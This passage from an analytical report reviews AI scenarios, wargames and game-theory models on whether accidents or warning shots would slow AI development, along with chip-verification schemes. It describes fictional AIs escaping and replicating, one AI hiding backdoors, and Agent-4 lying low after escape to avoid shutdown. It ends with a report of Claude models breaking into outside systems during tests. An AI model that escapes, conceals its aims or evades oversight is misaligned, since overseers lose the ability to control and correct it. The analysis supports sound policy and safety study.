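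The worst accident before the endings of "Take-off" is far more serious than Nova's theft. In 2029, terrorists use a freely available model with its safeguards removed to help design a virus meant to harm particular ethnic groups, and release it at a major airport. Intelligence agencies have noticed signs of the plot, so flights stop just in time, and a lockdown contains the outbreak. A few people die, and the public is furious. Governments inspect laboratories, monitor wastewater, speed up vaccine production and require ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings. These are sensible responses to a virus, but nobody restricts AI, and more companies release superintelligent models in the following months.

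The theft of $140,000 leads to a pause and a deadly attack does not, partly because of timing. When Nova escapes, companies have been selling such agents for a few months. When the terrorists strike, AI is already essential to the economy, and the model they used is on computers all over the world, where nobody can recall it. People can also see the attack as a failure of biosecurity and fix that, while Nova's escape is hard to describe as anything but a failure of AI.

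Job losses slow development even less. In "Take-off", governments retrain workers for jobs that AI may take over within a year. In 2029, unemployment rises sharply in many countries with weak labour protection, and wealthy industries lobby to be shielded from automation, but "no clear policy emerges". In one ending of "Big AI", governments experiment with job guarantees and taxes on AI agents to pay for retraining. In the other, people protest while the American economy speeds up. Even in "Licensed utopia", where unemployment rises in some regions, governments give up on retraining and redistribute wealth instead.

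Unemployment spreads industry by industry rather than happening on a single date, as an escape does, and many people are getting richer at the same time. Governments can also offer compensation, which addresses the harm but not its cause. L Rudolf L's three "human-only" countries did restrict AI for economic reasons, but most of their people were gaining little from it. The countries that lead in AI would lose much more by doing the same.

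### Repeated crises in the Rogue Replication Timeline

Nova's escape is a single shock. The public stays wary, but companies resume work on more capable models within months. In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), Alvin Ånestrand, who writes the blog Forecasting AI Futures, imagines a series of crises that keeps pressure on governments. The scenario keeps the companies and models of *AI 2027* but departs from it in mid-2026, when a company publishes a model capable of rogue replication, meaning it can copy itself onto computers that no responsible person controls.

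Some people run the model carelessly, and others release it on purpose, with some cryptocurrency and instructions to earn more. By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are at large. About 70% of them focus on making money, legally or otherwise. Another 20% work on cyberwarfare, usually with a state's resources, and 7% have miscellaneous aims such as spreading a message or helping as many people as possible. The last 3% are destructive, some of them because people wanted to see what an AI would do if told to end humanity.

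Ånestrand counts an AI as rogue if the person who launched it can no longer control it, even if it still sends that person its earnings. Most of his rogues are therefore closer to runaway fraud schemes than to U3 or Sable. The destructive ones hack about as well as human professionals, and most of their attacks fail. They do the most damage by attacking victims with weaker defences that human criminals usually leave alone, such as disaster relief operations, and poorer countries suffer most.

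Governments can't get rid of all the rogue AIs without switching off most data centres, which would cost too much. They start to build systems for monitoring computing power. The crisis at first brings more work to OpenBrain, the leading developer, because governments ask it and other companies to help hunt the most dangerous copies, and the US Department of Defense hires it for cyber operations.

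In February 2027, China steals Agent-2, as it does in *AI 2027*. The United States responds by letting Agent-2 conduct cyberattacks by itself, and some copies rent computers from cloud companies. Someone at one of these companies notices large purchases in cryptocurrency and guesses that Agent-2 is running on its computers. If the company reported this, it would probably lose the equipment without compensation, so the company, or a dishonest employee, copies the model and sells it on the dark web. Within a month, anyone with enough computing power can run Agent-2. OpenBrain's rivals get it too and are soon only two months behind.

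In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public because it is dangerous. Once everyone has it, withholding it no longer protects anyone, so OpenBrain puts it on sale in April 2027. Here the crisis removes a restriction. Meanwhile, a terrorist group has started using a few copies of Agent-2 to develop a pathogen, though poor laboratory equipment will delay the group for months.

The public reacts strongly, and some protests draw more than 50,000 people. Eight percent of Americans call AI the country's most pressing problem, compared with 5% at the same point in *AI 2027*, and OpenBrain's net approval is −32% rather than −28%. These differences are small for a world with a million rogue AIs, so even Ånestrand doesn't seem to expect the crisis to transform public opinion quickly. A few million human activists and several hundred thousand rogue AIs campaign for AI rights, and a fifth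 of the public agrees that AIs should have some.

Many countries make it a crime to pay or help a rogue AI, though a few welcome the extra labour. Cloud companies have to verify their customers' identities thoroughly, which they oppose because rogues are profitable customers. The rules have limited success. Agent-2 can steal or invent an identity, hack its way in, or pay a person to rent the computers or trick them into it, and officials designed most of the rules for weaker models. By April 2027 there are about a million rogues. Their number has grown tenfold in five months, doubling roughly every month and a half, while governments were trying to reduce it. Ånestrand doesn't think this could go on for long, because Agent-2 needs so much computing power. He puts the limit at a few million copies.

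These rules target the computers that rogues can use and don't restrict how OpenBrain trains its next model. In Ånestrand's outline of the whole *Rogue Replication Timeline*, constant crises keep countries politically willing to coordinate, and the threat from Agent-4 forces the United States and China to work together earlier and more sincerely than in *AI 2027*. The world settles into two "half-worlds" of equal political weight that expand into the solar system together, with superintelligent AI overseeing them under a treaty. According to one reader's summary of the full story, the two countries get there by building an aligned superintelligence, while Agent-4 escapes, takes control of the other rogues and gets its own goals included in the system that governs everyone.

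Repeated crises thus lead states to cooperate, but not necessarily to slow down. They could agree to stop, or to build something strong enough to deal with the rogues. In this story, they end up with a superintelligence and a settlement that partly serves a misaligned AI. Whether that is a success depends on how much of the future Agent-4 gets and on what would have happened otherwise.

Readers disagreed about whether to prevent such crises. One suggested that OpenBrain should use its own AI to check whether publicly available models can replicate or help terrorists, and then lobby for laws requiring such tests before publication. Another thought this a bad idea, because a plague of rogue AIs would probably make the public more concerned about alignment. That is a risky way to raise awareness, since the rogues in Ånestrand's story cause a good deal of suffering and speed up the spread of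 Agent-2 before anybody benefits from the concern.

### Escapes that people notice

While planning his timeline, Ånestrand compared the assumptions of four earlier stories in which AIs escape. He stressed that he wasn't judging which was most plausible. In two of them, Clymer's and Branwen's, nobody notices the escape until much later, so it can't cause a slowdown.

In the third, *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, a fictional Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announces on 26 December that the company's best model has escaped and that it will focus on disabling the model. The AI, which calls itself ALICE, attacks public infrastructure, and riots break out. The US government sets up a Superintelligence Defense Initiative about a week later. By New Year, ALICE has telephoned the president with demands. The leading developer changes course at once, but ALICE is already able to negotiate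 with the United States.

The fourth, *AI and Leviathan*, begins with several weak AIs that leak onto the internet and spread like a computer worm. Everyone knows about them, and countries rush to take control of computing and telecommunications, while websites demand proof that their users are human. Progress is slower than in the other stories, which gives people longer to prepare, yet some engineers still appear to build a superintelligence without much care. Ånestrand comments that better preparation doesn't really help against superintelligence unless people have solved alignment and enforce the solution.

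An escape seems most useful as a trigger when the AI is too weak to hide or win, as Nova is. A stronger AI has a reason to avoid setting off any alarm. For his own story, Ånestrand expected that Agent-4 would lie low after escaping, to avoid provoking a drastic response such as a worldwide shutdown of AI chips. Frightened people who discovered its escape could sincerely support either pausing development until they had dealt with it or speeding up to build smarter AIs that could fight it, and Ånestrand wondered which they would choose.

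### Would a real warning shot change policy?

Nate Soares doubts that a warning shot would make governments act wisely. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he recalls that in early 2021 he told people in the effective altruism movement to treat the aftermath of COVID-19 as practice for AI by trying to get a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. If they couldn't manage this after a pandemic that had killed millions, he argued, they wouldn't get governments to coordinate on AI.

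He thought the biological case was much easier. The government often pays for the research, so it could stop paying. Only a few researchers care about continuing, while AI has enormous commercial interests behind it. The danger from viruses is also concrete and easier to follow than the abstract argument about AI. Yet by 2022, despite what he called a valiant effort, the campaign had achieved almost nothing. Anyone who expects governments to respond to an AI accident should therefore explain why sensible advisers will have so much more influence by then.

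The comparison is weak because nobody has established that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, whereas everyone knows where Nova came from when it escapes. For gain-of-function research, the pandemic was at most a possible warning shot. Soares could reply that even a small chance of having caused a pandemic should be enough to stop research with so little benefit. That is a good argument about what governments should do, but they may well find it easier to act on a known cause than on a possible one. Smith and colleagues found support for this in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, where players wanted incompatible responses to a cyberattack depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

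Other replies to Soares offered better precedents. One commenter listed the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the repair of the Y2K computer bug, the American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, and the tracking of asteroids. In some of these cases, governments acted before any harm occurred. The commenter suggested that a response depends on factors such as whether the danger threatens decision-makers personally, how suddenly it arrives and whether a ready-made policy exists. A British reader had found it surprisingly easy to influence pandemic policy. Another noted that American campaigners normally expect a major reform to take six to ten years, so failure after one or two years proves little.

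A defender of Soares answered that AGI is harder than anything on that list. The defender argued that relying on governments would require some sign that outsiders can get a government to perform far better than it ever has, and that COVID-19 was probably the best chance to test this. Kokotajlo thought the only viable counterargument was that governments are large and strange, and can fail at an easy task while succeeding at a harder one. This gave him perhaps a 10% hope that governments would behave sensibly on AGI, especially after warning shots. He wrote that COVID-19 was one example and not overwhelming evidence.

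Events since 2022 don't fully support either side. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the United States now seems inclined to stop publicly funding gain-of-function research, though there is hardly any international coordination. The warning may have worked, but slowly and in one country. A five-year delay could be acceptable in virology, but in most of these scenarios superintelligence arrives less than five years after the first warning.

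A commenter on Soares's post suggested that a warning shot might lead the top AI companies to agree to slow deployment, which could give safety researchers a couple of extra years without any new law. Another commenter reported that a prediction market gave only a 7% chance of a prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

The supplement also contains a stronger argument than the one from COVID-19. Yudkowsky and Soares think any AI disaster people survive will almost certainly involve a fairly stupid AI, because a superintelligence wouldn't make clumsy mistakes. People may learn the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist made a biological weapon with AI, companies could say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say the model had been too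 stupid to notice and the next one should be cleverer. Similarly, after the airport attack in "Take-off", governments improve biosecurity and leave AI alone.

Engineers can learn from a disaster if they understand the machine well enough to find the cause. After the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable source to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and redesigned the spacecraft. AI developers usually retrain the model as a quick fix, without learning exactly what went wrong. Investigators of Nova's escape could close the backdoors and still not know which part of the training had led Nova to hide them. It would then be unclear when to end a slowdown, because nobody could tell whether the problem had been fixed.

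Gwern Branwen objects to the idea of a warning shot. He argues that calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation, because by definition nothing terrible happened that time. Someone else will call the same event a minor bug that the company has patched. This objection fits the 2026 papers well. It fits Nova less well because there were real victims, but FrontierAI could still have presented the affair as a modest fraud that it had stopped.

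If an event serves as a warning only once people interpret it, it matters who has an interpretation ready. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the United States overthrowing the government of Iraq after 11 September. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government and now had an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could similarly use a minor AI accident to obtain a ban on superintelligence, provided that people in several governments had prepared for it. But people who want to speed up AI development can prepare too. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* cites Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, as a shock that changed institutions. In the United States, it led institutions to put more money and effort into the space race.

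*Preparing for a warning shot* argues for planning ahead because almost nobody is working on what to do when a warning comes, particularly an ambiguous one. Early arguments about AI safety often assumed that the first serious sign of misalignment would come too late, but the author thinks this now looks less likely because capabilities develop unevenly and progress may be slower than people feared. "Diplomacy" suggests starting with how to verify a halt in training and how to decide when it can end. Its governments had a working group on verification more than a year before Nova escaped, but by 2029 they still had no reliable way to check a halt and no agreed test for ending one.

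## Rivalry between states in national-security scenarios

In "Diplomacy", the American and Chinese presidents settle for a ban on public release partly because neither can check whether the other has stopped. This distrust is a main subject of scenarios by national-security researchers. In most of them, news of a rival's progress leads a government to speed up its own AI development.

Rivalry gives a government reasons not to slow down. A breakthrough abroad leaves it less time to catch up. A theft of model weights wipes out a lead that a careful government might have used to work on safety. A model that can find flaws in software is immediately useful to a spy agency, which has to assume that its opponents will soon have one too. Rivalry will slow a government down only if its leaders believe either that the rival will stop as well or that carrying on will be worse for them than falling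 behind.

### "Arms race" and the offer of a pause

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of CFG's five scenarios. In one of them, "Arms race", the escalation starts with a new cyber capability. In mid-2026, FrontierAI shows the US National Security Council a model that has, on its own, found unknown flaws in widely used software. A Chinese competitor, UnboundAI, is close behind, and power shortages limit the building of new American data centres. The president sets up a secret project in which the three leading AI companies work with the government in state-owned data centres that have no outside connection. About 200 people know the truth, and the companies' other employees hear vague lies.

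China soon finds out. It merges its AI companies into a consortium, stops them from publishing model weights, and orders its chipmaker SMIC to prioritize AI chips over phone chips. Chinese intelligence also plans to steal FrontierAI's weights, but it waits because a later model will be worth more and it will probably get only one chance, since the Americans would tighten security after a theft. In early 2027, an insider who has worked at the company for two years helps copy several recent models.

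The theft slows nobody down. American officials discover it quickly but keep quiet, order background checks at the leading companies, and prepare a secret cyberattack in return. A month later, the United States stops European manufacturers from selling China chipmaking tools or spare parts. By June 2027, China has caught up. It keeps the stolen models out of its military operations, in case somebody has tampered with their training data, but uses them to speed up the training of its own. Despite having caught up, Chinese leaders begin to view American dominance in AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's existence, now that they can see what the American systems do.

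Both projects become an open secret that year, after the president of the European Commission hints at the American one in a speech. Officials reveal very little at congressional hearings, and protesters in several countries demand transparency but don't get it.

In February 2028, the American cyberattack cuts much of the power to China's main AI site and sets its work back by a month. China attacks the power grid near American data centres, but gas generators limit the damage. These attacks slow development against the developers' will and make the Chinese president more desperate. Forecasts suggest that the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029, and the president fears that it could then shoot down China's missiles or disable them before launch.

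In July 2028, the Chinese president proposes in a worldwide broadcast that China and the United States pause military AI, and links the deal to China's actions in the Taiwan Strait. Many governments partly support the idea, and Britain and India lead the effort to bring the two sides together. The United States refuses because it sees no point in an agreement it can't reliably verify.

American leaders have other reasons to be suspicious. The offer comes from the country that has fallen behind again, and it carries an implied threat to Taiwan. It also covers only military AI, so even if the promise were kept, neither country would have a plan for AI that improves itself. But the stated reason for the refusal follows from one of CFG's starting assumptions, that nobody in this scenario can reliably prove who is training advanced models or where. The refusal is plausible given that assumption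 but is not evidence for it.

### War or a pause under nuclear threat

Both endings begin a month later, at Taiwan. In "Hot War", Chinese troops land on the island. Each side has automated much of its military command, so retaliation starts within seconds, with little human review. Thousands of American drones fly out of hidden stores, and the factories of Taiwan's leading chipmaker explode. When the war turns against China, its president orders strikes on American data centres to cut off the AI that US forces depend on. The United States hits Chinese data centres and warns that it will treat any further attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike.

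The story ends there. The loss of chip factories and data centres would presumably slow AI a great deal, but nobody has decided to slow it. Both militaries depend on AI more than they did before the war and would have strong reasons to rebuild.

In "Multipolar World", Chinese ships blockade Taiwan. The United States gives China 72 hours to withdraw. The Chinese president answers that nuclear action is possible unless the United States halts its secret AI work, and the American president decides to make concessions. The United States pauses selected military AI programmes on condition that China does the same. It also promises not to add export restrictions on AI hardware and to leave Chinese infrastructure alone. China lifts important tariffs and guarantees supplies of minerals used in chips and batteries.

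The United States accepts under threat a pause much like the one it has just turned down, even though it still can't verify that China is complying. At least in this ending, it was willing to make a deal without verification once the likely consequences of refusing were bad enough.

A nuclear standoff triggers the slowdown, without any new discovery about misalignment. At first, the slowdown covers only the military programmes that frightened the other side. Companies then start selling models they had previously kept for government contracts, but by this time a developer can improve a model using work that looks just like ordinary customer use. Because inspectors can't tell the two apart, governments impose sweeping restrictions on commercial AI as well. Markets fall further, and a pause meant for weapons freezes much of the civilian economy's use of AI.

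### "The Corked Bottle" and RAND's seven other futures

In "The Corked Bottle", one of RAND's eight scenarios, AI malfunctions on a large scale and, for example, damages critical infrastructure. Governments worry about further accidents and international instability, so they agree on a treaty, which the United States and China both sign. It requires countries to restrict AGI development and to let international monitors into their data centres, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 provides for inspections.

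Both countries then cheat on the treaty by continuing to fund AGI work, though at a much slower pace, because each wants the advantage of having AGI but fears what its own might do. Inspections are patchy, so each country watches the other for indirect signs of violations, such as a run of scientific breakthroughs, unusual economic growth or new infrastructure. Their armed forces explore military uses but struggle to test the systems well enough to trust them. The scenario ends with both governments considering whether to break the treaty openly or to use systems just short of AGI in peacetime military operations.

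Pavel and colleagues class this as a halt, but they describe a slowdown that two governments have so far kept from collapsing although both are cheating. Even so, development is much slower, and the restrictions keep AGI away from terrorists and other unaccountable groups. Indirect signs of a secret project are a poor safeguard, though, because a burst of scientific breakthroughs would probably appear only after the project had succeeded.

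The scenario depends on the accident happening early enough for governments to react, and on AGI remaining so expensive that only a few countries or companies can build it. The accident was apparently added later. Pavel and colleagues tested draft scenarios in 26 interviews with experts, and the description of "The Corked Bottle" they gave the interviewees mentions no accident. In that version, people stop developing AGI because the evidence persuades them that the risks are too great, rather than slowing down in response to a crisis as they do in the revised version.

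RAND wrote eight scenarios, one for each combination of two factors: whether one actor leads or several compete, and whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives. Pavel and colleagues chose the outcomes for their impact, not their probability. In all but "The Corked Bottle", hardly anyone chooses to slow their own work.

| Scenario | Outcome | Does anything slow development? |
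|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The United States and its allies are ahead | Only for their adversaries, who can't get enough chips and data |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China have roughly equal AGI | No; each tries to deny the other resources and fails |
| The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and other groups have AGI | No, despite accidents and possible disasters |
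| The New '90s | The United States is far ahead | Only abroad; Washington takes control of AGI and limits who gets it |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China gains most | No; the United States is busy with unemployment and unrest |
| The AGI Coup | Misaligned AGIs dominate | No; cautious developers fall behind, and society comes to depend on the AGIs |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China acts to stop an American lead | Yes, through conflict |

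AI damages critical infrastructure in both "The Corked Bottle" and "The Wild Frontier", but the damage leads to a treaty only in "The Corked Bottle". In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap to build, and so many people are building it that no agreement among a few governments could stop them. Pavel and colleagues' assumption about cost therefore influences the outcome at least as much as the accident does.

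In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", a rival's fear of losing causes the slowdown. China sees American AI pulling ahead while export controls deny it advanced chips, and concludes that waiting will make things worse. It might then threaten or attack Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's reasoning before Pearl Harbor, and cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme as an example of countries taking risks to hold back a rival's technology. They also give reasons for restraint, since China has nuclear weapons and depends on world trade in a way that Japan in 1941 did not. The scenario doesn't describe the war itself or how fighting would end AGI development.

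### A lead to spend and the threat of sabotage

Several of RAND's scenarios have the United States slow other countries down to protect its lead. A government could use a few months of such a lead to be more careful and still finish first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which Pavel and colleagues list among earlier detailed AGI scenarios. Aschenbrenner expects some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, as officials realize what the models can do and worry that China will build AGI first.

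Government involvement would mostly speed up development, because the state can provide security and help build enormous data centres. Later, if the United States had a comfortable lead at the critical moment, it could choose to slow down and use part of that lead to make the AI safe. Theft of the weights would remove that option, which is one reason Aschenbrenner wants much tighter security at the companies. The same logic applies in "Arms race", where FrontierAI has lost its lead by June 2027, along with the time that could have been used for safety. But a lead only makes a slowdown possible. Someone inside the project would still need a reason to slow down, and few outsiders could provide one if the project were secret.

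Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to intervene before a country can enjoy such a lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They think sabotage would be relatively easy, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

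When deterrence works, no sabotage takes place because the leading country expects an attack if it goes too far and holds back. That expectation triggers the slowdown, which consists of whatever work the country gives up to avoid being attacked. No accident or alarming test result has to come first. The limit also covers internal development.

For this to hold, the country that is behind must notice in time that its rival is close to a breakthrough, it must be able to do serious damage, and the leading country must believe that it would. "Arms race" does not meet the second condition. China has more reason to attack than the United States, but its attack achieves less because the Americans have generators. Even the more successful American attack delays China by only a month. One such attack a year would slow a project by about a twelfth, and stopping it would take an attack nearly every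 month.

Stronger sabotage would slow development more but bring the two countries closer to "Hot War". A leading country that fears an attack can also move its computers underground or hurry to finish before the attack comes. The argument for this kind of deterrence is therefore strongest if data centres remain large and hard to hide, and if both governments know roughly which projects the other would attack. If they don't know this, a country could provoke an attack by accident, or attack a project that posed no threat.

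### What officials want in an exercise

In all these stories, one writer or team decides what both governments do. Exercises let other people make some of those decisions. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations, and Smith and colleagues describe four runs of Robot Insurgency in unusual detail. RAND held them over two months starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them senior, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

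Each run takes two hours and needs no preparation. The players act as the president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the National Security Adviser. The game is set 12 to 18 months in the future, with politics and technology much as they are today. In the first turn, somebody has hijacked vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. The players don't know who is responsible. One week later in the game, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world, taking over factories for unknown reasons.

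The first turn shows how rivalry can hinder the response to an AI accident. If China was behind the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, and a government that guessed wrong might mobilise against the country whose help it needed most, so players in every run wanted a quicker way to identify an attacker. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

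In the second turn, all four groups wanted international cooperation, including with China, and thought a private channel to Beijing should exist before any such crisis. They also wanted to be able to shut down particular machines and networks without switching everything off, but doubted the government could do it.

Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five plans that players asked for, none of which is a pause in AI development. One is a plan for developing and deploying AI rapidly. In every run, at least some players wanted this ability, arguing that the country would need AI to defend itself against attacks by AI. Experienced people facing a crisis far worse than Nova's theft of $140,000 asked for selective shutdowns and, in some cases, more AI.

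The exercise is better evidence about first reactions than a scripted story, but the players had two hours to deal with an emergency, and a debate about the next training run would more naturally come weeks later. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise shows that Americans might seek cooperation but not whether China would agree to it.

In another RAND exercise, Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who believed the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

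The game Intelligence Rising has a longer record. Drawing on 43 games over four years, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) conclude that AI races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that an unexpected crisis can dramatically change the course of development. The last conclusion gives some support to the idea that a crisis could trigger a slowdown, though the change could just as well be an acceleration.

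Planners disagree about how much governments can do before a crisis. Smith and colleagues think American policy on AGI will probably develop through specific incidents, so the best preparation is to have plans ready. CIGI, whose scenarios developed from a one-day exercise with Canadian officials in spring 2025, wants governments to act immediately. Canada would suffer from an accident or a war between the two leading AI powers, but it can't stop either power by slowing its own companies.

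In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict its speed. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes. Most of what the Robot Insurgency players requested would fit this strategy. The strategy needs no agreement with China, but it offers little protection against a misaligned AI that becomes too capable to resist.

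### A two-state pause in numbers

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a simple model of how worried two rivals must be before a pause between them can last. Two equally strong countries each choose a careful pace or a fast one. The first to build AGI receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one goes fast, the careful country still has a chance *x* of being first, where *x* is less than a half. If either goes fast, both lose an amount *c*, representing the danger of accidents, misuse or conflict.

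Against a careful rival, a country gains from going fast if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the expected benefit of a better chance of winning. If it is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. If *c* is larger, neither wants to race against a careful rival.

As an invented example, suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, and the careful pace means keeping to a pause. If both countries keep to it, each has an expected payoff of 60. A country that cheats wins 80% of the time, which raises its expected payoff by 24, to 84, before subtracting the expected harm from the danger.

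Suppose an AI accident would reduce each country's payoff by 200. If both governments think racing carries a 5% risk of an accident, *c* is 10. Cheating then yields 74, more than the 60 from complying, so both race and end up with 50 each. If they think the risk is 20%, *c* is 40 and cheating yields only 44. The break-even point is a risk of 12%.

This report adds a chance of detection to Abraham and colleagues' one-off game. Suppose the honest country has probability *d* of catching the cheat early enough to start racing too, which makes the contest even again. The expected gain from cheating then falls to 24(1 − *d*), and the pause holds if *c* is larger than that.

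| Perceived risk of an accident | Expected cost to each country | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | more than 92% |
| 5% | 10 | more than 58% |
| 10% | 20 | more than 17% |
| Above 12% | More than 24 | None |

Evidence of danger and verification can therefore partly replace each other, since the more worried governments are, the less reliable inspections need to be. But inspections must be good enough to deter the less worried government. If the United States sees a 10% risk and China a 1% risk, that government is China. A test result that both governments accept would then help much more than one that alarms only the Americans.

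The pause in the last row of the table also depends on each country believing that the other is keeping it. If both see a 20% risk and neither can detect cheating, then with these numbers a country should keep the pause only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that its rival is doing so. Below that, it does better to race, even though it would prefer that nobody did. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination problem. Verification helps even though neither country wants to cheat, because it gives each a reason to trust the other.

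The model also suggests why the United States changes its mind in "Multipolar World". Abraham and colleagues count instability between great powers as part of *c*, so a threat of war has the same effect as a greater risk of accidents. If the American government saw a 5% risk of an accident, an additional 7% risk of an equally costly war would bring it to the break-even point. Sabotage increases the penalty for getting caught. If the honest country could damage the cheat's data centres badly enough to swap places with it, leaving the cheat with a 20% chance of winning, the required chance of detection would halve, from 58% to 29% in the second row of the table.

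These results depend heavily on the assumption that the countries are equal. A country that is well ahead, as the United States is in July 2028, gives up more by pausing unless the deal preserves its lead. The countries may also misjudge *A* and *B*. Abraham and colleagues note that racing could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls the country that raced. In that case, racing would improve its chances less than it expected, and a pause would be easier to keep.

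Abraham and colleagues also consider a race in rounds, where each round has probability *p* of ending without AGI. A country that cheats now can expect its rival to race in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is nine if *p* is 0.9 but one if *p* is 0.5. As AGI gets closer, the rival has less time to punish cheating. This suggests that a pause is easiest to keep when AGI still seems distant, but in "Arms race" China makes its offer when superhuman AI may be months away.

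Even with many rounds left, cooperation lasts in this version only if both countries earn more in the meantime from careful development than from a race. That is doubtful as long as faster progress brings better products and more investment. It would be more plausible if customers and governments refused to use AI they considered unsafe.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a similar dilemma between the United States and China but reaches a bleaker result. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but in a single round each country's best choice is to sabotage the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike, each of which makes the rivalry more dangerous. Root's model therefore gives less reason than Abraham and colleagues' to hope that repeated dealings will teach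 the two countries to cooperate. It also suggests a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who need the threat of sabotage to produce restraint, because the countries in Root's model carry out the sabotage.

The outlook improves only when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misalignment, misuse or the spread of AGI to others. These dangers could make cooperation worthwhile, which agrees with the lower rows of the table. But Root has in mind cooperation on non-proliferation. Two governments could work together to keep AGI from everyone else while still developing it themselves, as they do in "The Corked Bottle".

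### How a government might catch a cheat

The chance of detecting a violation depends partly on what the two countries have agreed to stop. A ban on release, as in "Diplomacy" and Clymer's story, is fairly easy to check, because a rival can see what companies sell. Checking a halt to internal development requires looking inside data centres, including any the other country has not declared.

In "Multipolar World", by Özcan and colleagues, the European Union and several neutral countries organise the inspections. Auditors work at the main data centres and chip factories, using satellite images, tamper-evident cameras and devices that track hardware. If they can account for all the chips and confirm that nobody is using them for banned military work, most other AI can continue. But each of the two countries knows only the other's major sites. Satellites can't see small underground sites, no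 independent register of chips exists, and more efficient training would let a secret project manage with fewer chips. A government could also threaten the auditors or alter the camera footage.

"Unstable pause", one of the endings of "Diplomacy", describes a more technical approach. Chips would have tamper-resistant cases and built-in software that monitors how people use them for training. In theory, this would make even a complete halt verifiable, but someone might remove or bypass these safeguards, or secretly make chips without them. The United States and China could place auditors in each other's chip factories, but either country might bribe them. Chips already in use would also have to be replaced with tamper-proof versions, which in "Multipolar World" would take about two more years of peace.

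Detection also takes time, which favours an early agreement. As another invented example, suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a secret project. Their chance of finding it within a year is about 72%, which would be enough for the 5% row of the table. If the project needs only three months to reach AGI, their chance is about 27%, and the same pause would fail.

Inspections can also have side effects. Every few months in "Multipolar World", the United States or China accuses the other of cheating, and cyberattacks and threats of missile strikes follow. Neither goes further, because neither wants to start a war over intelligence it can't confirm. After each crisis, they reluctantly give the inspectors more power. By early 2029, the European Union is at the centre of the inspection system and argues that it needs advanced AI of its own, because it can't monitor the technology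 without understanding it. The United States and China agree on condition that they jointly oversee Europe's supply of chips and other equipment, and the pause becomes a three-way standoff.

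## How the scenarios compare with the incidents and delays of 2026

Real companies and governments also lack the means to check on each other. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. In Karnofsky's story, B makes a similar request after failing to get a pause, and A turns it down.

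Several of the scenarios cover 2026. In Kokotajlo's forecast, people explain away the safety findings. In Clymer's scenario, an AI called U3 takes over its company's data centres in March, and in Ånestrand's, about 100,000 rogue AIs are at large by November. Nothing that drastic happened, but models did break into real systems, and a leading company delayed a training run.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

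In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking skill, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret from another machine. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

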